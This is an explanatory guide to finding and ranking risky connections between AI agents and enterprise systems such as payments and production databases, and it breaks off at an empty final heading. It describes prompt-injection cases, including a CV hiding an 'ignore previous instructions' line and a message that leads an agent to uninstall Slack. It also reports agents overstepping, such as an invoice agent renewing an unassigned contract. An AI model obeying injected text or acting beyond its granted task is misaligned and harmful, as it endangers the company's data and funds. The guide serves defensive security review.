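# Finding and ranking the riskiest connections between AI agents and privileged enterprise systems

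## How agents connect to privileged systems, and what counts as a control gap

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often without a person approving each step. Companies connect agents to mail, customer records, payment services, production databases and other agents. Many of these are privileged systems, meaning that they hold sensitive data or can cause effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. A connection is any path by which an agent reads from a system, acts on it, or exchanges messages with it or with another agent. Some connections are harmless, but others are dangerous, such as one that would let a stranger's email trigger a leak of payroll data. A security review has to tell the two apart and rank the dangerous ones by risk.

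Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to a US government consultation on agent security widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

### The example company

An invented company will serve as the example throughout. It sells goods online and runs four agents.

| Agent | Reads | Can do | Takes requests from |
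|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff mail and shared files | Send mail | Staff |
| B | Customer tickets and customer records | Reply to customers; refund up to $200 | Customers |
| C | The production database (the live data behind the shop) | Administer that database, under a shared administrator credential | Staff and agent B |
| D | Payment requests | Approve payments up to $10,000 | Agent B and a supplier's agent |

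The payment service enforces both dollar limits one payment at a time. This small arrangement contains six risky paths, even though each agent looks reasonable by itself.

Sources disagree about whether a company should build it at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, C and D should not exist. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, assumes that agents will touch payments and production systems and addresses which limits and approvals should apply. A reviewer who finds C already running has to decide which limits and approvals it needs, even if the agencies are right.

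### What an agent is made of

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The rest of the agent supplies that ability through standing instructions from the company, tools (functions that look up an order or issue a refund, for example), memory kept from earlier work, and credentials (secrets that other systems accept as proof of identity). Software called the harness connects these parts and runs the tools, but it does not necessarily isolate the agent. As OpenAI points out, isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it.

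Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent system into model, harness, tools and environment. It warns that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. The connections therefore need review however good the model is.

### One request, from sentence to changed record

Suppose a customer writes to B: "You charged me twice for my March order. Please refund one payment of $40."

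Controls can apply as soon as the ticket system receives the sentence. The system can check that the writer has signed in as the customer in question, and it can label the ticket as low-trust input, meaning content that an outsider or unauthorised person can write and an agent will read.

Next the harness builds a prompt from the company's instructions, the list of tools, any relevant memory and the ticket. A control here governs what may enter the prompt. B needs only this customer's records, and notes from one customer's ticket should not appear in another's. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes attacks in which a poisoned memory entry stays inactive until a later session, when it reappears as trusted context.

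The model reads the prompt and proposes a step, such as looking up the March order. Nothing outside the agent has happened yet. Training and instructions can make bad proposals less common, but they can't block them.

The agent's proposal goes to the harness, or to a separate gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can check the proposal against the task. If the task concerns one customer, for example, the gateway can allow a lookup of that customer's orders but block an export of the whole customer table. The harness then attaches a credential, which the issuing service can limit to read-only access to that customer's data for ten minutes.

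The customer database checks the credential and returns the order. The harness adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) single out this loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, because an agent may fetch material for the model many times. Each round can bring outside text into the prompt. Even a customer record may include text the customer wrote.

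The important call comes next, when the model proposes the $40 refund. The payment service can reject any refund above $200, any refund on an order it billed only once, and any refund to a card other than the original, or it can hold the refund until a person approves it. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment service fits this advice because it handles the actual amount and destination, whatever led the agent to request the refund. Network rules around the agent's machine also restrict where it can send data.

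Finally, the service writes the refund to the customer's account. If a log links the refund to the customer, the agent and the task, someone can notice a mistake and perhaps reverse it.

### Reading, acting and exchanging messages

When an agent reads from a system, data flows to the model. For example, an agent might open a payroll spreadsheet in a shared folder without changing anything there. If it can also send mail, it could email the payroll data to someone who shouldn't have it, and a reviewer who approved reading and sending separately would miss that risk. Reading is also risky because the text can influence what the agent does next.

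When an agent acts, it calls an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program offers to others. B's refund is such a call. The harm a call can do depends on what the API accepts, which is often much more than the task requires.

Messages between agents mix requests with claims. B may ask D to approve a payment and add that the customer has returned the goods. D then relies on B for the truth of that claim as well as for the request. Xu and colleagues point out that false evidence can mislead an agent even if nobody has tampered with its instructions, so an attacker does not need to insert a command. For example, if the supplier's agent sends D an invoice for goods that never arrived, D may follow its own rules correctly and still pay it.

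A connector, software that gives an agent access to an outside service, can carry any of this traffic. Other firms write many connectors, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and using tools and data. A single calendar connector might read appointments, book meetings and relay messages from another company's agent. Its description and output also go into the prompt, so the supplier writes part of the model's input. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read. A past approval of "the calendar" therefore gives a reviewer very little information about what the connector can do now.

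### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication from authorisation, two terms that people still confuse. Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorisation grants a principal (the person or program that holds the permission) access to certain information. An agent can be correctly authenticated and authorised and still take an action that nobody wanted.

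OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that the invoices can keep moving. Its credential works, and the company may well permit the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody assigned to the agent. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked, and conventional software would have stopped because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and pay for the subscription.

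By the 1975 definition that payment was authorised, since the principal had access to the payment service. But the definition leaves out the task. A permission list usually records who may use what, but not why, and an agent can use its permissions in ways that the person who granted them never considered. Booth and colleagues' draft, which is collecting answers from industry but does not yet supply any, lists the unsolved parts as questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of an action and how it proves its authority for a specific one.

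Permissions also go stale. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company grants a support agent broad access at start-up and never rechecks it. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old decisions to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object and designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier result (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

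### What counts as a control gap

A control gap is a harmful effect that a connection makes possible and that no enforced control outside the agent would prevent, limit or reveal in time. The definition is strict, and disagreements about particular cases tend to be about what a few of its words mean.

Instructions to an agent do not count as a control "outside the agent". If B's instructions forbid refunding the same order twice and the payment service does not check, a double refund is a gap, even if B has never issued one. Advice does not count as "enforced". A second model that reads B's refunds and flags odd ones may be useful, but OpenAI treats such reviews as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A "limit" on each action may not limit the total. The $200 ceiling caps one wrongful refund, but fifty of them make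 $10,000, and if no control counts them, the gap is the total. Whether a control acts "in time" depends on when the effect becomes irreversible. An alert an hour after a payment order is soon enough if the bank sends payments overnight, but too late if A has already mailed a customer list to a stranger.

A control gap exists only if an agent can complete an action it shouldn't, so a failed attempt doesn't count. OpenAI describes a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a repository whose files tell it to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may well try, but if the repository's rules reject the change and the agent has no permission to merge code, the company loses some time and nothing reaches production. A gap can exist without an attacker, because an agent that misreads a ticket can complete the same wrongful refund as one manipulated by a fraudster.

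### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though the writer has no authority to instruct it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same prompt, and may follow the candidate's line.

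Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Web developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which mark part of the query as data so that the database never executes it. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Filters for known phrases fail because attackers can keep rewording their commands. Marking outside text as data, or training models to give it less weight, makes attacks harder. David C predicts that the problem may never go away, and though that forecast is uncertain, reviewers should not plan on a fix. The same post equates the impact of a successful injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools,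 and reviewers can use that rule to judge any connection.

A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy. It has high privileges, and someone who lacks them gets the program to use them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for each task.

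Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. A reviewer who reads an agent's code and instructions will therefore miss this kind of fault unless they also read its grants. C is in the same position as the compiler, because it takes requests from B and carries them out as an administrator.

### Least privilege, tokens and delegation

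The standard way to reduce such damage is least privilege, the principle that programs and users should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, reprinted by Levchenko). The Australian Signals Directorate gives the small example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Determining which privileges an agent needs is hard because nobody can fully predict which actions a task will take. David C passes on a simple rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, B could look up the customer's own orders while reading the ticket, but it could not issue the refund, because no customer can. The company would have to move that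 step to a person or to ordinary software.

A token is a digital credential that lets whoever presents it use a service within a stated scope and time. B might hold one that lets it read a single customer's orders for ten minutes. Because a stolen token also works for the thief, the Australian Signals Directorate warns against tokens that never change or that several agents share. Many services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, which MCP also relies on. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token bound to the agent and to the person who started the work. The agent would then exchange it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and action.

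Delegation is the passing of authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. When a member of staff asks C to correct a delivery address in the database, C should be able to do only what she is authorized to do. But C signs in with the shared administrator credential, so the database gives the request an administrator's rights, and its log cannot show whether the change came from her, a colleague or B. If it came from B, the request may have originated in the text of a customer's ticket. OpenAI proposes that every access request establish who is acting, on whose behalf, and for what purpose, in a form that another system can verify, but C's credential establishes none of these.

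## Listing the agents and the credentials they hold

The example company's four agents came with a table. In a real company the reviewer has to build that table, and the official list of approved agents is a poor guide. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that one Fortune 500 company had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its staff's machines. This anecdote comes from a keynote in which the security company CrowdStrike launched the product that did the counting, and the total depends on how the product defines an agent.

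### Where to look

The search should start from credentials, because an agent can do very little in a company's systems without a key, token or account, and the system that issued it usually has a record. CloudEagle, a software vendor, points out that the usual ways of catching unapproved software are not enough, because sign-in logs, browser monitoring, expense data and consent screens all record something a person did. If someone builds an agent inside a platform the company already pays for, the agent leaves a credential behind even though nobody signs in or buys anything, and an administrator may have approved the whole platform months earlier.

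This order starts with the records that reveal most about an agent's access:

1. The identity provider, which holds the company's accounts and handles sign-in. Filtering for accounts of type "agent" is not enough. In Microsoft's Entra, as Semperis explains, newer agents have their own account type, but those that Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry created before that type existed look like any other software account.
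2. OAuth grants, which let an outside tool into a company account. Each shows the tool, the person who agreed and the scope. Okta's *AI agent discovery*, a product guide, gives the example of an employee who grants an AI tool full access to the company's Salesforce data.
3. Cloud service accounts, API keys and secrets managers (stores from which programs fetch passwords). The reviewer checks which program uses each credential. SailPoint sells a tool that works this way: when an AI client uses a known key, the tool lists the agent along with the key's owner and permissions.
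4. Agent-building platforms and connector registries. The platforms list the agents that staff have built, and the registries list MCP servers and other connectors.
5. Network and endpoint logs, which can reveal agents running on staff laptops.
6. Expense records, which show subscriptions that staff bought for themselves. A receipt proves only that somebody paid for a product, so the reviewer has to ask the buyer what it connects to.

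Agent C would be the hardest of the four to find. Its administrator credential may exist only in the database, in which case the identity provider has no account for it. The database's connection log might show an administrator signing in from a server that no engineer uses, and B's settings should list C among the agents B can call.

### What to record

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, wants a registry to record who owns each agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it authenticates. To help a reviewer rank connections, each entry should also state the agent's purpose, its inputs and who can write them. It should also name the other agents that the agent exchanges messages with, because connections combine into longer paths.

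A filled-in entry for C might look like this:

| Field | Entry for agent C |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the database team, by name, who has accepted the role |
| Purpose | Correct shop records and do routine maintenance on request |
| Where it runs | A company server in the cloud |
| Credentials | One database administrator password with no expiry date; two engineers and the nightly backup also use it |
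| Data | Every table in the production database, including all customer and order records |
| Actions | Read, change or delete any record; create accounts; change permissions |
| Inputs | Staff requests; messages from B, which may repeat a customer's words; text that customers typed into their own records |
| Other agents | Takes requests from B and returns results to it |
| What the log shows | "Administrator", whether C, an engineer or the backup acted |
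| How to cut it off | Change the password, which also stops the backup until someone updates it |

The data and actions fields describe what the credential permits, whether or not the agent has used that access. C's credential allows it to delete the customer table, so the actions field includes deletion even if C has spent a year only correcting delivery addresses.

Software can fill in part of an entry. The agent inventory in Microsoft Defender, for example, lists each agent's platform, model, tools and MCP servers. Someone who knows the work still has to explain what the agent is for and whose text reaches it.

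An entry is complete when a colleague who has never seen the agent could use the entry to cut off all the agent's access and know what else would stop working. This requires an owner who has agreed to the role. The reviewer also has to read each credential's scope in the system that issued it, because design documents go out of date. If nobody can fill in a field, the reviewer leaves the entry open and assumes the widest access the credential allows.

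It is harder to establish that the whole list is complete. One workable test is to assign every live credential to a person, an ordinary program or a listed agent. Any credential left over belongs to an unlisted agent or to nobody, and both cases need attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the part of the Australian Signals Directorate behind the joint guidance on agents, recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. It also recommends denying access to any agent or key missing from the registry, which makes the registry an enforced control.

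### Registration, discovery and asking staff

Central registration requires teams to register an agent before it gets a credential. This is the best way to learn the agent's owner and purpose, since whoever requests the credential has to supply them. It misses any agent whose builder skipped the form, and an entry becomes outdated when someone later gives the agent another tool. Refusing unregistered keys prevents much of the skipped registration, but an agent that uses an employee's login can still avoid it because it doesn't need its own key.

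Automated discovery finds agents that nobody reported, but only in the places the tool monitors. SailPoint acknowledges that no single source covers everything. Okta's browser plugin captures OAuth grants only in managed browsers. Microsoft's network discovery traces an agent's traffic to a user, device and process, but for local agents it needs Microsoft's client on the device and TLS inspection, which decrypts traffic so that the company can examine it. Microsoft's endpoint discovery covers only supported agents on enrolled devices. All of these methods could miss a home-made script on a contractor's laptop. Neither Okta's guide nor Microsoft's network guide gives a detection rate, but a company could estimate one by setting up a few harmless test agents and counting how many the tool finds.

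Asking staff takes little effort and can reveal what the tools miss, such as the contractor's script and the reason for it. But the answers depend on how people understand the question. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 63% of respondents agreed that teams describe AI agents inconsistently (Baron, 2026). Asking "Does any AI tool open your mail, change records or run commands for you?" is therefore safer than asking "Do you use agents?" People also keep quiet if they expect to lose the tool. Okta, which sells an alternative, warns that blocking unapproved AI without other measures pushes its use further out of sight.

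A first inventory should start with the credential search and the staff questions, because these cover agents that already exist. A new registration form should come later, and it will keep the list current if registration is enforced.

### Agents that borrow an identity

When an employee gives an agent her own login, the systems it uses record its activity under her name. No new account appears in the identity provider, and whatever the agent reads looks like her normal access. An agent using a shared account is also hidden, because the account is already listed with a known purpose and another program using it adds no new entry. In both cases, the agent gets every permission attached to the account, including those it doesn't need.

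The trouble often surfaces during an incident. In *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that investigators may struggle to tell an agent's actions from a developer's, and that revoking the credential can disrupt other services that rely on it. C's entry shows both problems. A third arises when an employee leaves and her access token remains valid after her account is closed, because her agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

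The lasting fix is to give each agent its own identity and keys, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises. Until then, a reviewer can look for accounts that sign in at all hours, connect from a server instead of a laptop, or work faster than a person could. These signs only suggest an agent, because ordinary scripts behave the same way.

### What companies report about their agents

Six surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies have not finished listing their agents and the credentials they hold. Three are from the Cloud Security Alliance: Baron's, one on unknown agents and incidents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Okta surveyed security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a fifth survey. *Palo Alto Networks report finds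 organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) summarises the latest, Palo Alto Networks' *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*, which concentrates on software development.

| Survey | Respondents and date | Sponsor | Broad question | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 57% at least moderately confident that agents have clear identities and suitable access | 32% can "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's |
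| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security, which sells agent discovery | 68% report high confidence in their visibility | 82% found a previously unknown agent in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Sample size not given; released April 2026 | Zenity, which sells agent security | None | 15% have a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents |
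| Okta | 306 security executives, completed June 2026 | Okta, which sells identity management | 47% confident they can identify all their agents | 45% confident they can authorise what individual agents do |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported October 2026 | Unconfirmed; an executive of the security vendor Illumio comments on the results | 84% claim visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every agent action |
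| Riley | 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, published November 2026 | Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software | 97% at least somewhat confident they can secure their AI supply chain and applications | 40% unable to reconstruct what an agent did |

Companies' confidence mostly falls as the question gets narrower. A company may claim "visibility" because it has a dashboard, but auditing every action requires a record of each one. A reviewer who hears this claim should pick one change an agent made last week and ask who requested it.

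Two of the headline figures are easy to misread. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the question was whether they had discovered any in the past year, and a company that searches harder will discover more. In Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents from people, but that figure covers everyone who did not answer "very clearly", including companies that can tell them apart reasonably well.

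Agents often run under shared accounts or a person's identity. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations run agents under shared accounts, 31% under a person's identity, and 36% under an identity of the agent's own. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups can overlap. Okta reports a lower figure, 21%, for shared credentials or broad service accounts, but the two surveys are not directly comparable because Okta asked how companies govern agents' access. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53% said their logs record agent activity under a developer's identity or personal token.

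Organisations also differ in who decides how agents get access. Among those Baron covers, security teams decide in 28%, developers in 21% and IT in 19%, while 9% have no clear owner for the decision.

74% of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though this is an opinion about agents in general and nobody measured the permissions. Only 18% said that an agent's own permissions typically determine its access. Zorz reports that most respondents thought limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, yet only about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, which he said rarely happens.

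For high-impact actions, 59% of the organisations in Baron's survey apply policy restrictions, 53% require human approval and 32% run checks while the agent works. 39% chose logging and monitoring after the fact only, which may reveal harm too late to count as a control. Only 11% of the organisations in the Token Security survey automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope. Old credentials also linger. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials change, and only 21% in the Token Security survey have a formal process for retiring agents. Riley reports that companies take an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets.

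These surveys record what people say their companies do and cannot show which gaps cause the most loss. In the Token Security survey, 65% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance lists data exposure, disruption and financial loss among the consequences, but does not trace them to particular connections or missing controls. A company that does not know which agents it has will also miss some of their incidents.

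Aembit and Token Security each paid for their own survey, helped write its questions, and sell a remedy for the problem it found. Similar results from several vendors are weaker confirmation than they appear, because all the vendors benefit from the same answer.

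## Tracing what each agent can reach and cause

An inventory describes agents one at a time, but some of the worst potential harm is visible only when two entries are read together. Agent B's entry lists customer tickets among its inputs and agent C among the agents it can call. Agent C's entry lists a credential that can delete the customer table. A stranger's ticket could therefore lead to the table being deleted, but neither entry shows this on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one fails because each permission in a chain can look innocuous even when the whole chain is dangerous.

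A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, shows such chains. A whiteboard is enough to draw one for four agents. Security teams have long drawn graphs of the steps an attacker could take through a network. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, an established program that derives those steps from logical rules, to applications built from agents.

### Drawing the graph

The points, or nodes, are inputs, agents, credentials, systems and outside destinations such as a supplier's bank account. Arrows follow the direction that data or influence travels. A read arrow runs from a mailbox to the agent that reads it. An act arrow runs from an agent, through a credential, to the system it changes. A send arrow runs from an agent to an outside destination. A delegate arrow runs from whoever asks for work to the agent that does it.

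Credentials need their own nodes because they determine what an action can do, and because the person who calls an agent may have far less access than the agent's credential grants. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), a product announcement from the security company SpecterOps, describes agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that sign in to other services with their maker's credentials. An employee who cannot open a sensitive resource may still reach it through such an agent. If the agent also accepts anonymous callers, anyone with the link can use the maker's access. Different teams may have approved the public link and the use of the maker's credentials, each for good reasons.

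Some credentials come from the machine an agent runs on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent in a container that holds cloud keys, which any command the agent runs can use. In Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1, an agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs of a scenario with secrets in its environment. An agent may also be able to start a build pipeline, a program that tests and releases software, with wider privileges than the agent has. The graph needs an arrow from the agent to the pipeline and another from the pipeline to everything it can change. An inventory of the agent's tools would show only the first arrow.

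Each input then gets a trust level based on who can write it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates authenticated sources, such as signed-in users, from unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and outside files. That division is too coarse for the example company. A signed-in customer is authenticated but has no authority over other customers' records, so tickets and the text customers type into their own records count as low-trust input.

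Each effect gets a severity rating based on how much harm it would cause and whether anyone can undo it. High, medium and low are enough at this stage, since precise scores come later in the review.

Two kinds of arrow are easy to leave out. One agent can influence another without exchanging messages, by writing to a file or table that the other reads. Messages also carry influence in both directions, because the agent that receives a task sends back a result that may contain instructions. Parisel therefore treats every channel between agents as two-way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping one graph of who holds authority and another of where content came from. A tool belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to use it and the tool's output may be untrustworthy. A reviewer can show both kinds of information in a single drawing by labeling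 the arrows.

### The six paths

A risky path runs from a low-trust input to a consequential effect with no independent decision along the way. A decision is independent if a person or an enforced rule can stop the effect using information that the input's author does not control. A manager's approval of a payment is not independent if the manager has read only B's summary of the ticket. D's decision is not independent either if it relies on B's report that goods were returned. A dollar limit reduces the harm a path can cause but does not close the path.

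To find the paths, the reviewer starts at each low-trust input, follows the arrows forward, and stops at any independent decision. In the example company, the reviewer finds four paths by checking the agents one at a time and two more by following their messages.

| Path | What could go wrong | Enforced limit today |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail → A → outside recipient | A stranger's email gets A to forward the payroll file | None |
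| Ticket → B → refund | B refunds an order that the customer never returned | $200 per refund, no total |
| Ticket → B → reply | B includes another customer's details in its answer | None |
| Supplier's message → D → payment | D pays an invoice for goods that never arrived | $10,000 per payment, no total |
| Ticket → B → C → production database | C carries out a harmful change as administrator because B asked for it | None |
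| Ticket → B → D → payment | D pays a false claim that B passed on | $10,000 per payment, no total |

A reviewer who checked only B's own tools would record small refunds and a privacy problem, but messages between agents could also lead to $10,000 payments and the loss of the production database. Parisel calls this wider reach effective autonomy, which counts the actions of every agent that B can influence as part of B's exposure. The count is deliberately cautious, because an arrow from B to C shows only that a ticket could influence C, and C might still refuse the request.

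Two details of the drawing affect how the company can fix the problem. C returns results to B, so B's reply to a customer could include anything in the production database, possibly more than the customer records B can open itself. C also reads every table, including text that customers typed into their own records, so a hostile customer can get text to C without involving B. The table does not list this route separately because it has the same author and effect as the path from tickets to the database, but blocking B's messages to C would leave it open.

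A large company has too many links to examine by hand. Parisel proposes drawing an arrow only if two agents can influence each other and their combined actions span enough of the organisation. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and departments below it. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. Suppose a refund belongs to Finance and a database change to Engineering, and the database has the highest sensitivity. Only the whole company contains both, so D is 0 and d is 2 × ½ = 1. Two equally sensitive resources inside one department have a D of 1 and a d of 0.25. For two agents that exchange messages, the method takes the largest distance between any action of one and any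 action of the other, and it draws the arrow if that number reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

The formula is useful for finding links that cross departments. As Parisel acknowledges, it is a poor guide to damage, because two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero even if one reads a table and the other deletes it. That difference has to be recorded in the severity labels.

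### Reading three measures off the graph

One of OpenAI's three measures for comparing agents is the reachable surface, which is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. To find it, the reviewer follows every arrow out of the agent, including arrows to other agents, and ignores all controls.

The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The reviewer goes over the same arrows again, deletes those that a control blocks, and writes the limit beside those that a control restricts. The reviewer does not delete an arrow just because the model has been instructed not to take that action.

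The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. To find it, the reviewer follows each remaining path to that decision and picks the worst effect that comes before it.

| Agent | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff mail and shared files; any email address | Disclosure of anything in them to anyone | The payroll file in a stranger's inbox |
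| B | Tickets, customer records, replies and refunds; through C and D, the production database and payments | Disclosure of customer data, loss of the database, and any number of refunds up to $200 and payments up to $10,000 | Deletion of the production database, through C |
| C | The whole production database, its accounts and permissions; replies to B | Loss, alteration or disclosure of any record | Deletion of the production database |
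| D | Payment requests and the payment service | Any number of payments up to $10,000 each | A run of such payments, since no control counts them |

For A and C, the first two measures are almost the same, which means that enforced controls block little of what either agent can reach. The measures diverge once a company adds controls. If a database engineer had to approve every deletion, based on a staff request that C cannot edit, C's reachable surface would stay the same, but its maximum completed effect would fall to a harmful change in the records.

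Requiring approval for one action rarely removes all the risk. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it is sent. The approval limits sending, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. A reviewer who looked only at the sending step would underestimate the remaining risk.

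### Finding the cuts that remove most paths

The graph also shows where to put a control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, maps the paths from an attacker's content to an unsafe action and marks the points where a defence could break them. In the example company, some points lie on several paths.

| Single cut | Paths it removes | Cost or remaining hole |
|---|---|---|
| Stop B from reading tickets | Refund, reply, production database, payment through B | B has no work left |
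| Have a person check every refund and payment against order and delivery records | Refund, supplier's payment, payment through B | Staff time on every transaction |
| Withdraw D's power to approve payments | Supplier's payment, payment through B | People approve those payments again |
| Block B's messages to C | Production database | Customers' text in the database still reaches C |
| Let A send mail only to colleagues | Outside recipient | Staff send outside mail themselves |
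| Limit B's lookups to the signed-in customer | Customer data in a reply | B can still ask C for other records |

Cutting B off from tickets removes four of the six paths but defeats the purpose of having B. The best cut that leaves all four agents with work is the check at the payment service, which removes three paths because every refund and payment passes through it. The company could reduce the staff time the check takes by letting ordinary software match small refunds to returned goods.

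The value of a cut depends on the severity of the paths it removes as well as their number. Blocking B's messages to C removes only one path, but that path ends in the loss of the production database, and the block may disrupt very little if B rarely needs C. A reviewer should look for the cut that removes the most paths and the least disruptive cut on the most severe path, and make both if they differ.

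### Graphs that follow a request as it runs

A reviewer draws the graph in advance, but some researchers have software draw one while the agents work and use it to block actions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the clearest example, SEAGENT, which is designed to stop agents from doing anything beyond what the user's request requires.

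SEAGENT starts each round with two nodes, the user and the first agent, and an arrow between them. It adds a node for every tool call and records the call's arguments in that node. SEAGENT also adds an arrow back to the agent when a tool returns a result, and an arrow between two agents when one messages the other. Every tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and document stores have simpler labels.

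Before a tool runs, SEAGENT compares the graph with a list of policies. Each policy specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One policy denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity. Because it matches paths of any length, it can catch a confused deputy, where an unverified agent gets a more privileged agent to call the tool on its behalf.

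Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a text message that contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, the work-chat program. When the user asks an agent to read new messages, it reads the text and passes the instruction to the settings agent, which tries to remove Slack. Viewed alone, that last call is a settings agent changing a setting. The graph connects the call to the message, and SEAGENT blocks the call.

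On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAGENT. SEAGENT also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. It wrongly flagged none of the harmless tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. It correctly completed 71.34% of two-tool tasks, compared with 79.27% for the unprotected agent.

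These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. Both false alarms came from labelling Wikipedia as unverified, and Ji and colleagues suggest a real deployment could label it as trusted. That would end the false alarms but also let through an attack planted in a Wikipedia article. Ji and colleagues also assume the tools themselves are trustworthy, and SEAGENT allows any action that no policy matches.

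The evidence is thinnest for messages between agents, which are part of the example company's worst path. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks through these messages, so they used a case study in which a malicious browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open a door. They also ran multi-agent tasks to measure speed and success, but turned the policies off because the tools were simulated. These tests therefore don't measure how many legitimate requests between agents the policies would block.

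The published policies would probably block too much if applied to B. One of them denies any write action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unverified outside content. If the company labels tickets as unverified and refunds as moderately sensitive, B can never issue a refund after reading a ticket. Siu and colleagues explain that labels alone cannot fix this, because the same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what it was for. An honest customer and a fraudster follow the same path from ticket to refund. They differ in whether the goods came back, which a returns record can establish.

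### Maps from settings and maps from logs

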